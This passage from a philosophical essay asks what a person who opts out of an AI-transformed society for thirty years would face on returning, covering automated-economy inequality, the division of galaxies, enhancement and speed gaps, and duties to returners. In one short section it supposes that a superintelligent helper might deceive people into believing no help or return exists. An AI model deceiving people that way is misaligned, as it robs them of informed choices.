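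After full automation, people's incomes would depend on what they own. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction and earned the same return after full automation, they estimate that the Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But they expect the rich to go on saving more and finding better investments, which would keep widening the gap.

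Joan would lose her wages, and her region might also lose its chance to catch up with richer ones. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and putting underused workers to work on them. If Trammell and Patel are right, this will slow or end, and countries' incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital each began with. If Joan's whole region voted to rejoin, the labour its people brought would not be needed. Their property might not help much either. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house does nothing to produce robots, computers or energy. A returner who had kept her old house might find that it had lost much of its relative value, even if it was in good condition.

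The argument depends on a strong assumption, full automation. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines could produce every good or service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. If people keep wanting important things that only humans can supply, labour stays scarce and its share of income could rise. They make no claim about when full automation will arrive or how long growth will last afterwards. In a note they added in January 2026, they say people might still work and absolute wages might be very high. Joan could therefore earn a comfortable living at 60 without ever catching up with people who owned capital when she left.

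Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would have to be worldwide because owners can move new investment so quickly. If capital earns 100 per cent a year and a country raises its tax, an investor with equal holdings there and abroad can send all new profits abroad and have twice as much capital there within a year. This tax could pay for a returner's share without anyone having saved it for her. Another of their suggestions would unintentionally hurt Joan. They consider requiring people to spend a minimum part of their wealth, with the state confiscating any of that minimum they fail to spend, so that heavy savers' wealth cannot outgrow everyone else's. A person who is away for thirty years spends almost nothing inside the transformed society, so she would lose money this way unless the law exempted her savings or her trust.

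Trammell and Patel think that if governments managed to limit inequality permanently, the future could belong to the people with the most children. The per-head rule would then apply to Joan again, and her equal share would shrink as other families grew.

### Whether it matters if everyone is rich

By early 2026, fear of this outcome had become a slogan in Silicon Valley, where people talked of having only a few years to escape the "permanent underclass". In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander (2026) names Trammell and Patel's essay among the articles that inspired the worry, which he thinks is misplaced. He expects either annihilation or unlimited plenty, with only a "tiny shoreline" of possibilities in between where a few oligarchs own everything. Even then, he says, people will be fine, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of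 his wealth, which would leave everyone with at least a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. He thinks people who spend these years trying to get rich will have wasted an extraordinary moment in history for a moon 20 per cent bigger than everyone else's.

Alexander is partly joking, but his reply separates absolute wealth from relative influence, which the share formulas conflate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that there are between 10^21 and 10^23 stars in the part of the universe we could ever affect. If Joan comes back and receives an entire solar system, she is richer than anyone who has ever lived, but an equal division among 8 billion people would have given her at least 100 billion stars. If influence over the rest of the universe comes from ownership, she has practically none.

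How much this should bother Joan depends on what she came back for. If she wanted a cure for her illness, a peaceful house and time with her son, a tiny share is plenty. She will care more about relative wealth if she wants something that production cannot multiply, such as a particular beach or a say in the rules. A tiny share might also be too little if she wants to keep growing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* grants that people could live very well on very few resources, but points out that a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so people without considerable resources could never grow to the level of the strongest minds. A small enough share could limit Joan's ability to participate as well as her equal standing.

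Alexander's worst case also leaves the absent person dependent on a gift. A donor may choose which moon she gets and on what conditions, and future donors may prefer other causes. In an automated economy, she couldn't put pressure on anyone by withholding her labour. I would worry less about this if she had an enforceable right to the same moon.

A more basic objection is that the whole discussion takes property for granted. *on owning galaxies* disputes the view, which its author finds among serious people, that OpenAI shares will one day be tradable for moons and galaxies. It argues that supposing property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence takes a "huge lack of imagination".

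If that is right, the heirs Trammell and Patel describe inherit nothing of value, and Joan's savings and trust are worthless too, because both depend on somebody honouring a thirty-year-old claim. An allowance or an equal share per person depends less on old records, because the people or AI in charge can grant either one on the day she arrives, though they can also refuse. Institutions stable enough to honour every old share certificate might well be stable enough to tax the owners, so permanent inequality requires institutions that protect property for ages without ever redistributing it. That could happen, but nobody has shown that it is the most likely result.

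The formulas also assume that growth stays steady, that a price index can still give useful comparisons after thirty years of new goods, and that the authorities can agree on who counts as a person. An error in any of these assumptions could easily affect the result more than the choice between a 5 and a 10 per cent return.

### What people can claim only once

A latecomer can buy a newly built robot, but she cannot be the first to claim a star. This makes little difference to most incomes at present, because natural resources receive only around 5 per cent of world income by Trammell and Patel's estimate. They think this share may stay low for a long time, but presume that it will rise to 100 per cent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. At that stage, growth no longer makes up for a reserve in two weeks, because nobody else can use a star set aside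 for Joan for as long as it burns.

The contest could begin in the Solar System. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize unowned resources there. These could supply a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough for the owner to outgrow everyone else without using force. The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims of sovereignty and ownership in space. *breaking the outer space treaty*, an opinion piece in Pirate Wires, blames the treaty for slow exploration. A ban on claims would help Joan if it lasted until she returned.

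Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything we send to reach them. Ord puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, and about three become unreachable every year. Over Joan's thirty years away, humanity would lose access to about 90 galaxies, or about 5 billionths of the total. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent, and one of a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord concludes that there is no real cause to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

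Expansion therefore gives the people inside no good reason to divide up the galaxies before Joan can return. She has more to fear from a race to settle them. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation already spread among the stars would find it relatively simple to launch a settlement of the whole reachable universe. *Space races*, a report that builds on that work, considers how a civilisation should settle space as fast as possible, including when one part of it is competing with another. The probes would need only a small fraction of a solar system's resources, so a minority could send them while everyone else was still discussing the rules.

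A latecomer with better engines might overtake those who left earlier. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe that leaves thirty years late on a billion-year journey arrives first if it is more than 3 parts in 100 million faster. But this works only while engines are still improving. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that superintelligence will reach the limits of technology long before it has settled the reachable universe. Once all probes travel at the same top speed, one that leaves thirty years late can't catch up.

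### How many galaxies each person would get

Writers sometimes illustrate the scale by dividing the reachable galaxies by the number of people, and get very different answers. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites Armstrong and Sandberg for a figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, a fifth of Ord's. The table shows how much each person's share depends on the assumptions when the galaxies are divided equally among 8 billion people.

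| Assumption | Galaxies | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate, at the speed of light | 20 billion | 2.5 each |
| The figure in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* | 4 billion | 1 between 2 people |
| Ord, counting only places from which a signal could return | 2 billion | 1 between 4 people |
| Ord, at a tenth of the speed of light | 20 million | 1 between 400 people |
| Ord, after a delay of 150 billion years | 55 | 1 between 145 million people |

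Speed has such a large effect because the reachable volume depends on the cube of the distance. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light brings within reach a thousandth of the galaxies that could be reached at the speed of light. On Ord's other assumptions, a top speed of about 58 per cent of the speed of light would be enough to reduce the number of reachable galaxies from 20 billion to 4 billion.

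A different estimate of how densely galaxies fill space could do the same. Ord multiplies the volume by a published density, gets 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounds up to reflect the uncertainty. He notes that astronomers may find many more small, faint galaxies. The count would then rise and the average galaxy would be smaller and fainter, but the amount of matter would stay much the same. Promising an outsider a fraction of the total is therefore safer than promising a number of galaxies. All his limits assume the standard model of cosmology, and he says they may not hold if the expansion of space is not accelerating.

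The row about returning signals matters for anyone who hopes to change her mind. Even at the speed of light, nothing could travel farther than half of the 16.5 billion light years and still come back. If a trust gave Joan a galaxy beyond that distance, she could in principle go there, but neither she nor any message she sent on arrival could ever return.

### How long an early division might last

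People have divided up land many times, but wars, taxes and spendthrift heirs have kept redistributing it. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) considers whether divisions made after advanced AI would last longer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the essay on this question, lists several developments that could make early choices persist, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings.

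These would affect a returner because an owner who never dies leaves no estate to divide, and an AI that enforces a contract need not retire or lose interest. Ord also estimates that after about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from one another, so nobody in one group could take anything from another or give anything back.

MacAskill says he is not very confident that such events will happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, to fall by about a third this century. He therefore thinks a good part of how well things go may be settled within decades, though most of it will stay open. This is his own judgment, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against. If he is roughly right, a person who opts out at 30 could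 easily miss the decisions that matter most.

Persistence could also work in Joan's favour. The AI that protects an oligarch's galaxy for a billion years could protect a reserved share for just as long, and an outsider needs a trust that no later government can raid. This depends on someone setting up the reserve before the division becomes permanent.

MacAskill proposes delaying widespread space settlement and restricting grabs of resources beyond Earth, to keep that division from happening too early. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds the idea of reauthorization clauses, under which major treaties on matters such as space resources would lapse unless the parties renewed them. Joan's son, who had no part in the original division, could ask for a share when the treaty came up for renewal. But the people inside could also cancel his mother's reserve at that point, while she was away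 and might not know about the vote.

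## Arguments about joining a society of enhanced minds

If nobody cancels the reserve and Joan comes back at 60 with a fortune and permission to stay, she can buy the house next to her sister's. But she may not be able to follow a conversation there, which depends as much on how her sister has changed as on Joan herself.

### Becoming disabled without changing

A person who can't read has little trouble in a village where nobody reads, but a lot in a city full of forms and road signs. In *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* (1996), the philosopher Allen Buchanan distinguishes a defect, which is a fact about someone's body or mind, from a disability, which also depends on what the people around her expect one another to do.

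He and three co-authors developed the idea in *From Chance to Choice*, a book on genetics and justice. Arneson (2002), in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, explains their account and criticises it. A society's dominant cooperative scheme is the set of shared practices through which most of its people work, learn and govern themselves. These practices have entry requirements, such as being able to read, and anyone who doesn't meet them can't take part fully. People made these practices and can change them, so when they choose a scheme, they also choose who will be disabled.

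On this account, Joan could return with exactly the abilities she had at 30 and still be disabled. Suppose ordinary contracts run to ten thousand pages because everyone can read one in a minute, and colleagues explain problems by sending each other memories. Joan could do neither, though nobody set out to exclude her. *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement* (Hughes, 2010) describes a similar view from disability studies, the social model, according to which a society's unwillingness to accommodate people creates barriers as much as their own limitations do.

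The people inside could shorten their contracts, but they would lose something by doing so. Buchanan and his co-authors think everyone has a legitimate interest in "the most productive and rewarding form of interaction" they can manage. This interest conflicts with the interest of anyone left out of that interaction. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow 2015) gives the example of a bridge game, which adults can't enjoy if a young child has to play too. The conflict explains why even kind people might build a society that Joan can't follow, though what they would owe her is a separate moral question.

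Arneson objects to talking about one dominant scheme, because it suggests one large decision about who is in and who is out. He thinks societies include people piecemeal. Someone might vote as wisely as anyone else but be unable to work where many people must coordinate complicated tasks, and someone else might be the reverse. He also sees no natural threshold at which participation becomes good enough. This improves Joan's prospects a little. She might understand a dispute about the local park and contribute to it, even if she could not understand the design of a power station.

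The exclusion could still cover most of what matters. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that adults today claim the right to run political institutions too complicated for children to take part in. Beings who could coordinate in much more sophisticated ways might claim the same right over ordinary adults. They might also become too different to sympathise with the people they left out. However, Douglas reports that Buchanan expects enhanced people to be more productive, which would lower prices and speed up science for everyone. Joan could therefore live very comfortably despite being excluded.

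Philosophers also disagree about whether Joan would only be less able than her sister or would also have lower moral status. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong*, Agar (2012) says Buchanan believes that no moral status is higher than a person's. If Buchanan is right, no enhancement could lower Joan's status relative to her sister's. Agar thinks that beings of higher status are possible, that creating them would be bad, and that risking it would be wrong. If he is right and someone creates them anyway, equal standing for Joan would be harder to defend.

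### Whether a late upgrade is already out of date

Robert Sparrow's argument about obsolescence in *Yesterday's Child* (2019) seems to count against the obvious remedy, which is to enhance Joan when she arrives. Sparrow supposes that parents can enhance their children by editing the genes of embryos, and that the technique improves quickly. Children conceived in 2035 would then have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030. Since the edits can only be made to embryos, each group would keep its original enhancements and fall behind every later group. Sparrow expects employers to want the newest young people for a few years and then lose interest in them.

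Critics doubt that progress would be so fast. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls that part of the argument speculation, though Sparrow assumes it only for the sake of discussion. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, accepts that supporters of enhancement must address the problem of rapid obsolescence, but doesn't think it settles the case against them.

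Whether an adult can upgrade matters more for Joan. Sparrow concedes that with other kinds of enhancement, people might replace the old version. In his 2015 paper, he goes further and says that nobody would need to fear obsolescence if everyone could update their enhancements whenever they went out of date. So the argument does not apply to upgrades that work at any age.

He gives several reasons why many upgrades might not. Some would work only on embryos. Some brain implants might need a young brain that can still learn to interpret their signals, which is why specialists prefer to give cochlear implants to children born deaf as early as possible. Surgery for one implant could scar the tissue the next one needs. A drug might create a dependency that rules out its successor. The newest version might always cost too much for most people to buy more than once.

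Joan has both advantages and disadvantages under this list. Her brain is 60 years old, but it has no scars from an earlier implant and no dependency on an earlier drug, so surgeons might find her easier to upgrade than her sister, who bought the first model. She also avoids a problem Sparrow describes, in which someone who relied on an implant instead of learning to read is left helpless when the manufacturer goes out of business. But if the best enhancements work only on embryos, her son has a stronger complaint than she does, because he missed his only chance before he was born as a result of where she lived.

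Sparrow sets aside a "singularity", in which technology advances so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. He bases his obstacles on medicine not very different from today's. A superintelligence might find a way to make an old brain learn like a young one, though nobody knows whether it could. Even if it did, Joan would have to learn to use what she had received, just as a deaf person with an implant has to learn to make sense of its signals.

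### A thousand years a year

The problem is easiest to see when the only enhancement is speed. Suppose the minds in the transformed society run on computers, 1,000 times faster than a human brain. That number is chosen for convenience, and nobody knows whether minds will ever run that fast. During a ten-year absence, the people inside would experience 10,000 years, roughly as long as humans have farmed. During Joan's thirty years away, they would experience 30,000.

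Conversation becomes difficult. If Joan takes a second to say hello, her sister waits nearly 17 minutes to hear it. An hour together takes about six weeks of her sister's time, and if Joan sleeps for eight hours, 333 days pass for her sister. A committee of people who think as fast as her sister could hold a three-hour meeting in under 11 seconds of Joan's time.

How long she would need to catch up depends on how much she can skip. Let *s* be the speed of the people inside, *v* Joan's own speed, *T* the years she was away, and *f* the fraction of their experience that a newcomer must learn in order to follow them. After *t* years back, she has to have learned *fs*(*T* + *t*) years' worth, because they keep going while she studies. If an hour of her study covers an hour of the required material, she draws level when

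*t* = *fsT*/(*v* − *fs*)

This works only if *v* is greater than *fs*. Otherwise, she falls further behind every day. The table gives some results for her thirty-year absence.

| Joan's speed | Fraction she must learn | Calendar time to catch up | Time as she experiences it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 per cent | 30 years | 30 years |
| Ordinary | 0.1 per cent or more | Never | She never catches up |
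| 1,000 times faster | 1 per cent | 111 days | 303 years |
| 1,000 times faster | 50 per cent | 30 years | 30,000 years |

To catch up at ordinary speed, a person who rejoins has to be able to skip more than 99.9 per cent of what happened. This is more plausible than it sounds, because schoolchildren learn the useful results of many centuries of mathematics in a few years without repeating the failures. Much of the society's 30,000 years will also have been gossip, games and meals, and some things inside it, such as the growth of a tree or the journey of a probe, can't have sped up a thousandfold. Researchers can partly measure today how much an older person with a good AI tutor can skip.

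But a summary can't give Joan the shared history that makes people friends. Her sister has lived 30,000 years since they parted, and may remember their childhood about as well as Joan remembers being two.

Speeding Joan up stops the gap from growing, and if she needs to learn only 1 or 2 per cent of the material, she can close it within months of calendar time. So enhancement on arrival is a strong reply to the speed problem. People who reject it mostly doubt whether Joan can sensibly choose it, whether she would survive it, or whether anyone should make it a condition of entry.

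### Choosing a mind she can't imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine being able to become vampires. Their friends have all done it and say that it is wonderful but that nobody can understand it beforehand. Paul argues that people usually make big choices by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and comparing them. Readers can't do that here, because they have no idea what being a vampire is like. The change would also alter what they care about, so it isn't clear whether their old or new preferences should decide.

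Joan's sister might tell her how good it is to think in four dimensions. Her sister may be sincere, but the enhancement that gave her the experience may also have made her the kind of person who likes it.

A mild version of this happened to Yudkowsky without any enhancement. In *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay from his Fun Theory series on what a good future might be like, he describes inventing a fictional world that was better than ours but in which he would be out of place. It had no science textbooks, for instance, because people there treated scientific discoveries as spoilers. He meant the idea to offend himself. As he worked on the world, he began to think that getting rid of textbooks might be sensible, and to wonder whether his older, more reassuring plans suited only people who live in constant danger of death. If imagining a society can change someone's views this way, living in it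 with an altered brain could change them much more.

Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out what it is like. That might be reason enough for a curious 30-year-old. Joan, at 60, has some more ordinary reasons that don't depend on what enhanced thought feels like. If she is dying and the enhancement would let her live to see her grandchildren, she knows why that would be good.

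Paul's argument also applies to staying put. Joan has never been a very ill 70-year-old in a half-empty town, so she can't imagine that life, just as she couldn't imagine the enhanced life she turned down at 30. The argument therefore gives her no reason to prefer the life she has. It better supports taking small, reversible steps, each of which would tell her something about the next. She could also ask people who had an enhancement and later had it removed, who are more useful witnesses than people who still have it. Neither method is perfect, since every step also slightly changes the person judging.

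### Whether Joan would still be there

A deeper worry is that a large enough change, made quickly enough, would replace Joan instead of improving her. How much the speed matters depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Derek Parfit gave an influential definition of psychological continuity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He counts the direct links between a person's mind on two different days, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character. The two are strongly connected if they have at least half as many links as almost anyone's mind has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of these strong connections, so a woman of 60 can be continuous with the girl she was at 6 even if they share few direct links.

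Suppose enhancement will eventually remove nine tenths of Joan's present links. If the change is spread over ten years, nearly all her links remain from each day to the next, and the chain stays unbroken. If surgeons make the same change overnight, she wakes with a tenth of the links and the chain breaks. On this definition, she could survive the change if it happened gradually but not if it happened overnight.

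Yudkowsky proposes a similar rule, though he is thinking about a good life more than about survival. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, he says people should grow smarter, but not so much smarter so fast that they can't integrate their new intelligence. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he also expects a good future to horrify people today if they arrive "without slow adaptation". Joan would meet all at once the changes that her sister has had thirty years to adapt to.

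Richard Ngo's story *The Gentle Romance* (2025) shows how someone who stays inside could change in small steps. A lonely programmer starts with a pair of smart glasses. He learns to read pictures in place of text, then relies on an AI that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, and after weeks of hesitation has a surgeon put an implant in his brain. Later he and his wife leave their bodies, and he barely notices the difference. They merge into one mind and eventually join a "hivemind" with their friends. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that real transitions would go well, but it shows how much Joan would have to accept at once if she came back at the end. Billions of people in the story stay outside the hiveminds at first and join later, but Ngo doesn't describe what that is like for them.

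There are two good replies to the worry about survival. The first is that the danger comes from losing links, and an enhancement could add abilities without removing anything. Joan's sixty years would be only 0.2 per cent of a mind that went on to live another 30,000, but Parfit counts the links that remain and doesn't require them to be a large part of the whole. The second is that the speed of a change depends on whose time it is measured in. If engineers first speed Joan up 1,000 times and change nothing else about her, she can spend ten years adapting step by step while less than four days pass for her son, who would see her change beyond recognition.

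This second reply assumes that she can run on a computer. Returners who doubt that an upload would really be them can accept only enhancements that leave the brain alive, and these may never make it 1,000 times faster.

### When the entry term is a new mind

Even if Joan could choose enhancement sensibly and survive it, she might not want it. If the transformed society admits only enhanced people, its offer to let her return is an offer to admit a different sort of person with her name.

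Douglas describes two ways in which enhancement that began as voluntary could become compulsory. Competition can pressure people so much that they have to enhance themselves just to keep what they already have. Or a government may see how productive enhanced people are and require enhancement by law. He points out that beliefs about productivity also helped to make primary school compulsory. Defenders of an enhancement law could cite this comparison, since school changes children enormously and hardly anyone says that it turns them into other people. But schoolchildren are still forming their values, while Joan has held hers for decades and opted out because of them.

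A society could answer most of the complaint by requiring enhancement for particular activities instead of for entry. People today need a licence to drive, but not to live in a town that has cars. Joan could live there unenhanced, and would need faster reactions only if she wanted to operate something that could kill a thousand people in a second. Medical treatment should also be available without enhancement. If she is dying, and doctors will cure her only if she also accepts an enhanced memory, it would be odd to call her agreement free.

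A society could also make enhancement the default and let people refuse it. Rakić and Ćirković propose this for moral enhancement, which changes how people behave towards others, in *A Future Political Framework for Moral Enhancement*. A default would suit a returner who has no strong views. Moral enhancement would be the most objectionable kind to make compulsory, because it would change the judgment she might use to object to it. Members of the society could reply that they need to be able to trust her. Sparrow suggests that morally enhanced people might have a legitimate interest in excluding others from their joint projects, since the benefits of cooperation depend on how everyone behaves.

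None of this removes the pressure of competition. If every employer, club and political party in the society expects enhancement, Joan's legal right to refuse it lets her live undisturbed at home but do little else. To make the right worth having, the society would need places where an unenhanced person can still do something that matters.

### Translators, slower districts and communities in between

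The easiest help to provide is an AI translator, which could turn the ten-thousand-page contract into two pages, answer Joan's questions and warn her about the clause that takes her house. Unlike enhancement, this changes her surroundings rather than Joan herself, but Wasserman and Campbell (2017) observe in *A More "Inclusive" Approach to Enhancement and Disability* that discussions of both enhancement and disability tend to draw that line very sharply. The same AI might help her equally well in her glasses or in an implant. If she objects to enhancement because she wants to be able to take it off at night, the glasses would suit her better.

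Translation leaves Joan dependent on the translator, however, because she can't check the two pages against the ten thousand. A second translator, built by someone else, could look for errors, but she would still be trusting both. Explanations also can't pass on everything. The children in Ngo's story play in four-dimensional worlds and find theorems obvious that the best human mathematicians struggled to understand. Their parent, who is far beyond any present human, can't follow them into most of the places where they spend their time. A translator could tell Joan that a theorem was true and what it was good for, but not make it obvious to her. Nor would translation help her much in finding work, because if the translator does all the difficult thinking, an employer can hire the translator alone. She would add something only where people wanted Joan in particular, as a friend, a witness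 or a voter.

Slower districts would solve more of the speed problem. A mind on a computer can usually run slowly as well as fast, so Joan's sister could move to a district that keeps human time and have dinner with Joan every Sunday. During a three-hour dinner, the sister would miss about four months of life among her fast friends. Some people would happily accept that, and others would visit only once. If enough people stayed, the district could have its own schools, theatres and courts, and Joan could take a full part in those.

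Communities in between might let Joan go further. If people can get along with others who think up to twice as fast, ten steps would lead from ordinary speed to about 1,000 times faster, since 2^10 is 1,024. She could stop at any step, and at each one she would have neighbours who understood both slower and faster people. This also fits the advice about small, reversible changes. But it depends on people being willing to live on the middle steps, and they have the same reasons to move up as she does. If the third and fourth communities empty out, someone moving up from the second would have to become eight times faster at once instead of twice as fast. The governing AI could fill the gap with artificial neighbours, which would help Joan practise, but she would have no real members of those communities to practise with.

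The hardest thing for any of these arrangements to provide is a share in decisions. A slow district would still be subject to laws that fast minds could debate and pass before Joan had time to read them. The fast minds could agree to keep every major vote open for thirty days, which would give her time to read a two-page summary and ask her son what he thought, but to them each wait would feel like 82 years. They would be unlikely to accept that for a tax rate, but they might for the division of distant galaxies, where, on Ord's figures, even a year's delay would lose almost nothing.

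## Arguments over what returners are owed

If the fast minds hold a vote open for Joan because they are fond of her, they can stop when they lose interest. But if they owe it to her, she can object if they stop, which matters most after a long absence, when few people inside remember her.

### A promise that lapses without anyone breaking it

Suppose that when Joan leaves at 30, the transformed society promises her only that nobody will ever stop her from coming back. When she tries to return at 60, the port she left from has closed, the people she meets no longer speak in sentences, and nobody has the job of deciding whether she may stay. She can't rejoin the society, even though everyone has kept the promise.

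The argument for a duty to maintain re-entry starts from this drift. The insiders keep changing and the outsiders mostly don't, so the two societies grow apart unless somebody works against it, and a promise not to interfere is worth less every year. For Joan to have an effective option, someone has to keep up five things:

- information, so that outsiders know they can return and roughly what they would be returning to
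- teaching that starts from what an outsider already knows
- a reserved share, so that she doesn't arrive with nothing
- an authority with the power to admit her
- a guarantor that can make the others do their part if they lose interest

Philosophers have debated a smaller version of this problem. Many liberals would let closed religious communities run their own affairs as long as members are free to leave. In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) calls that freedom an "empty promise" when the state does nothing to make it usable. She describes the "lost boys" of a polygamous American sect, the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints. Some left by choice, and the leader sent others away. Even among those who chose to leave, many ended up unemployed or addicted to drugs, which may have discouraged other boys from leaving.

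In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) counts the society a person wants to enter among the things that shape her right to leave. Ben-Porath quotes his earlier remark that a wider society open to people who leave matters most, but she thinks openness isn't enough. She asks for what she calls entrance paths, including adult education, colleges that seek out former members, support for former members' own associations, and the kind of help with housing and banks that immigrants sometimes get. Joan would need more help than the lost boys, who needed all this even though they already spoke the language of the society they entered and had the same kind of mind as everyone in it.

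Ben-Porath also asks who should pay. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev suggested that the Hutterites, who hold their property in common, should keep a small fund for members who leave. Ben-Porath would use public money instead. She argues that the wider society is the one that prizes free choice, and that it gains a member while the Hutterites lose one. The first reason applies to Joan if the transformed society claims to value her freedom. The second doesn't apply very well, because an automated economy gains almost nothing from one more worker.

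What insiders told Joan is a better basis for their duty to her than blame, because they could answer, with some truth, that she stopped and they didn't move away from her. If they said at the start that she could return, she relied on that when she left, and they break their word by letting the option deteriorate. Her claim is weaker if they told her plainly that leaving was final.

### Costs, brakes and temptations

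The reserve would cost the insiders little if few people left, but a school for returners would cost about as much for one pupil as for fifty, and decades might pass without a pupil. However, the society only has to preserve its ability to open a school, which mostly means remembering how unenhanced people learn, and its obligation to open one when someone returns. An AI that can teach Joan at all could probably do so cheaply. The duty also doesn't require the society to spare returners every loss. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that a culture anyone could leave without losing anything would not be a culture, and no one could restore much of what Joan gives up by returning, such as her neighbours.

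Insiders have a better objection if the duty requires them to stay compatible with outsiders. If nobody were allowed to become too strange for someone born before superintelligence to understand, the few people who opted out would limit what everyone else could become. Such a rule would impose the outsiders' way of life on insiders, even though the outsiders didn't want a way of life imposed on them.

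The duty to stay compatible with returners is much easier to defend if it applies to only part of the society. With translators and slower districts, most insiders could change as they liked. The objection that the duty holds insiders back still applies to votes that have to wait for a returner like Joan, so giving returners equal standing would slow insiders somewhat, whereas admitting them would hardly slow insiders at all. If a decision is permanent, insiders have their own reason to wait, since they could be wrong about it.

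The remaining objection concerns the danger to outsiders themselves. In *Devil's Offers* (2008), summarised for LessWrong readers by MinibearRex (2013), Yudkowsky argues that it is dangerous to live where a single failure of resolve, at any point in your life, can ruin you permanently. His examples include customised drugs and a cheap escape into virtual reality. A standing invitation to a changed mind could pose the same danger to someone who is happy outside but has bad weeks.

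Suppose an outsider has a 1 per cent chance each year of crossing into the transformed society during a low moment that would have passed. The chance that she has crossed after *n* years is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 26 per cent after 30 years and 95 per cent after 300. If crossing is irreversible, nearly everyone who lives long enough will cross, including people who would have refused on almost any day of their lives. Members of the transformed society could then cite the empty villages as proof that people prefer it.

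A three-month delay between asking to cross and crossing would prevent most of these mistakes, since few low moments last that long. The delay would be cruel to Joan if she had two months to live, so she should be able to get treatment as a visitor while she waits. Trial stays would also help, because they make an otherwise irreversible step reversible.

A reliable entrance could also weaken the outsiders' own institutions. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky worries that people who believe they can depend on help will stop using their own strength. If everyone in Joan's town knows that the very ill can cross, fewer people will train as surgeons, and those who refuse to cross will get worse care. Yudkowsky considers whether a helper could pretend that no help was coming and then step in anyway. He notes that this hadn't worked too well for central bankers, but that a superintelligence might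 deceive people better. However, Joan couldn't ask to return if the governing AI had convinced her there was nowhere to return to.

Ending the option to rejoin would only rush people into deciding early. These worries are therefore better reasons to make the offer quietly, with a waiting period and a chance to reverse the decision, than to withdraw it.

### The guarantor nobody can leave

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts hopeful futures by how they are supposed to work. Its author likes liberal pluralism best, in which communities with different values live side by side and people can leave any of them. But the author sees a serious gap in it. The right to leave requires a "non-exitable enforcement layer", an authority that can overrule anyone who tries to hold people back and that no one can leave.

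Joan's return needs the same backing. The guarantor must be able to overrule the governing AI if it turns her away, and her village council if it locks her up to stop her leaving. So it has power over her village for all thirty years, including those when she doesn't want to return. If she left because she didn't want to live under a superintelligence, she is still under the power of the one that guarantees her return, although she has escaped the one that governs.

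Ordinary states have a version of this problem. A citizen can leave her church or her town, but not the law that protects her when she does. For that reason, the survey describes the problem as probably not fatal, though harder when the guarantor has to restrain beings of vastly different abilities. The guarantor's role could also grow, because digital minds could be built never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going, and a right to leave would not help them. To prevent the creation of such minds, the guarantor would have to decide what kinds of mind anyone may create.

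The guarantor's own rules are also a problem. A later majority can cancel Joan's right if the rules are easy to change, but an early mistake lasts forever if nobody can change them. The author suggests rules that are hard but not impossible to amend, like a constitution, and concedes that a rule can become so hard to change that it is locked in.

In another group of futures in the survey, no guarantor has to enforce cooperation, because abundance and easy bargaining make it in everyone's interest. This works only for people whose cooperation others value. Joan has nothing the insiders need, so they would have no incentive to let her back in.

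A village that objects to the guarantor might offer to give up its right of return in exchange for being left entirely alone. An adult could perhaps make that bargain for herself, but she would also be making it for any children born there, who have the strongest claim to join the transformed world.

### Enough and as good

John Locke argued in 1689 that people may claim unowned things from nature by working on them, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. He says a man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody if a whole river is left. Joan's case tests this condition because the insiders may have claimed most of the unowned resources by the time she returns at 60.

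*Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick 1974) defends a weak reading of Locke's proviso on taking unowned resources. A strict reading would forbid taking anything once it ran short, because the next person would have less chance to take some too. Nozick forbids taking only when it makes others worse off because they can no longer use the thing, and he allows it even then if the taker compensates them. He judges whether they are worse off against a very low baseline, roughly how they would live if nobody owned anything. By that standard, an allowance that buys Joan at 60 what she could buy at 30 would be ample, even if her share of the economy had fallen to a few ten-thousandths of what it was.

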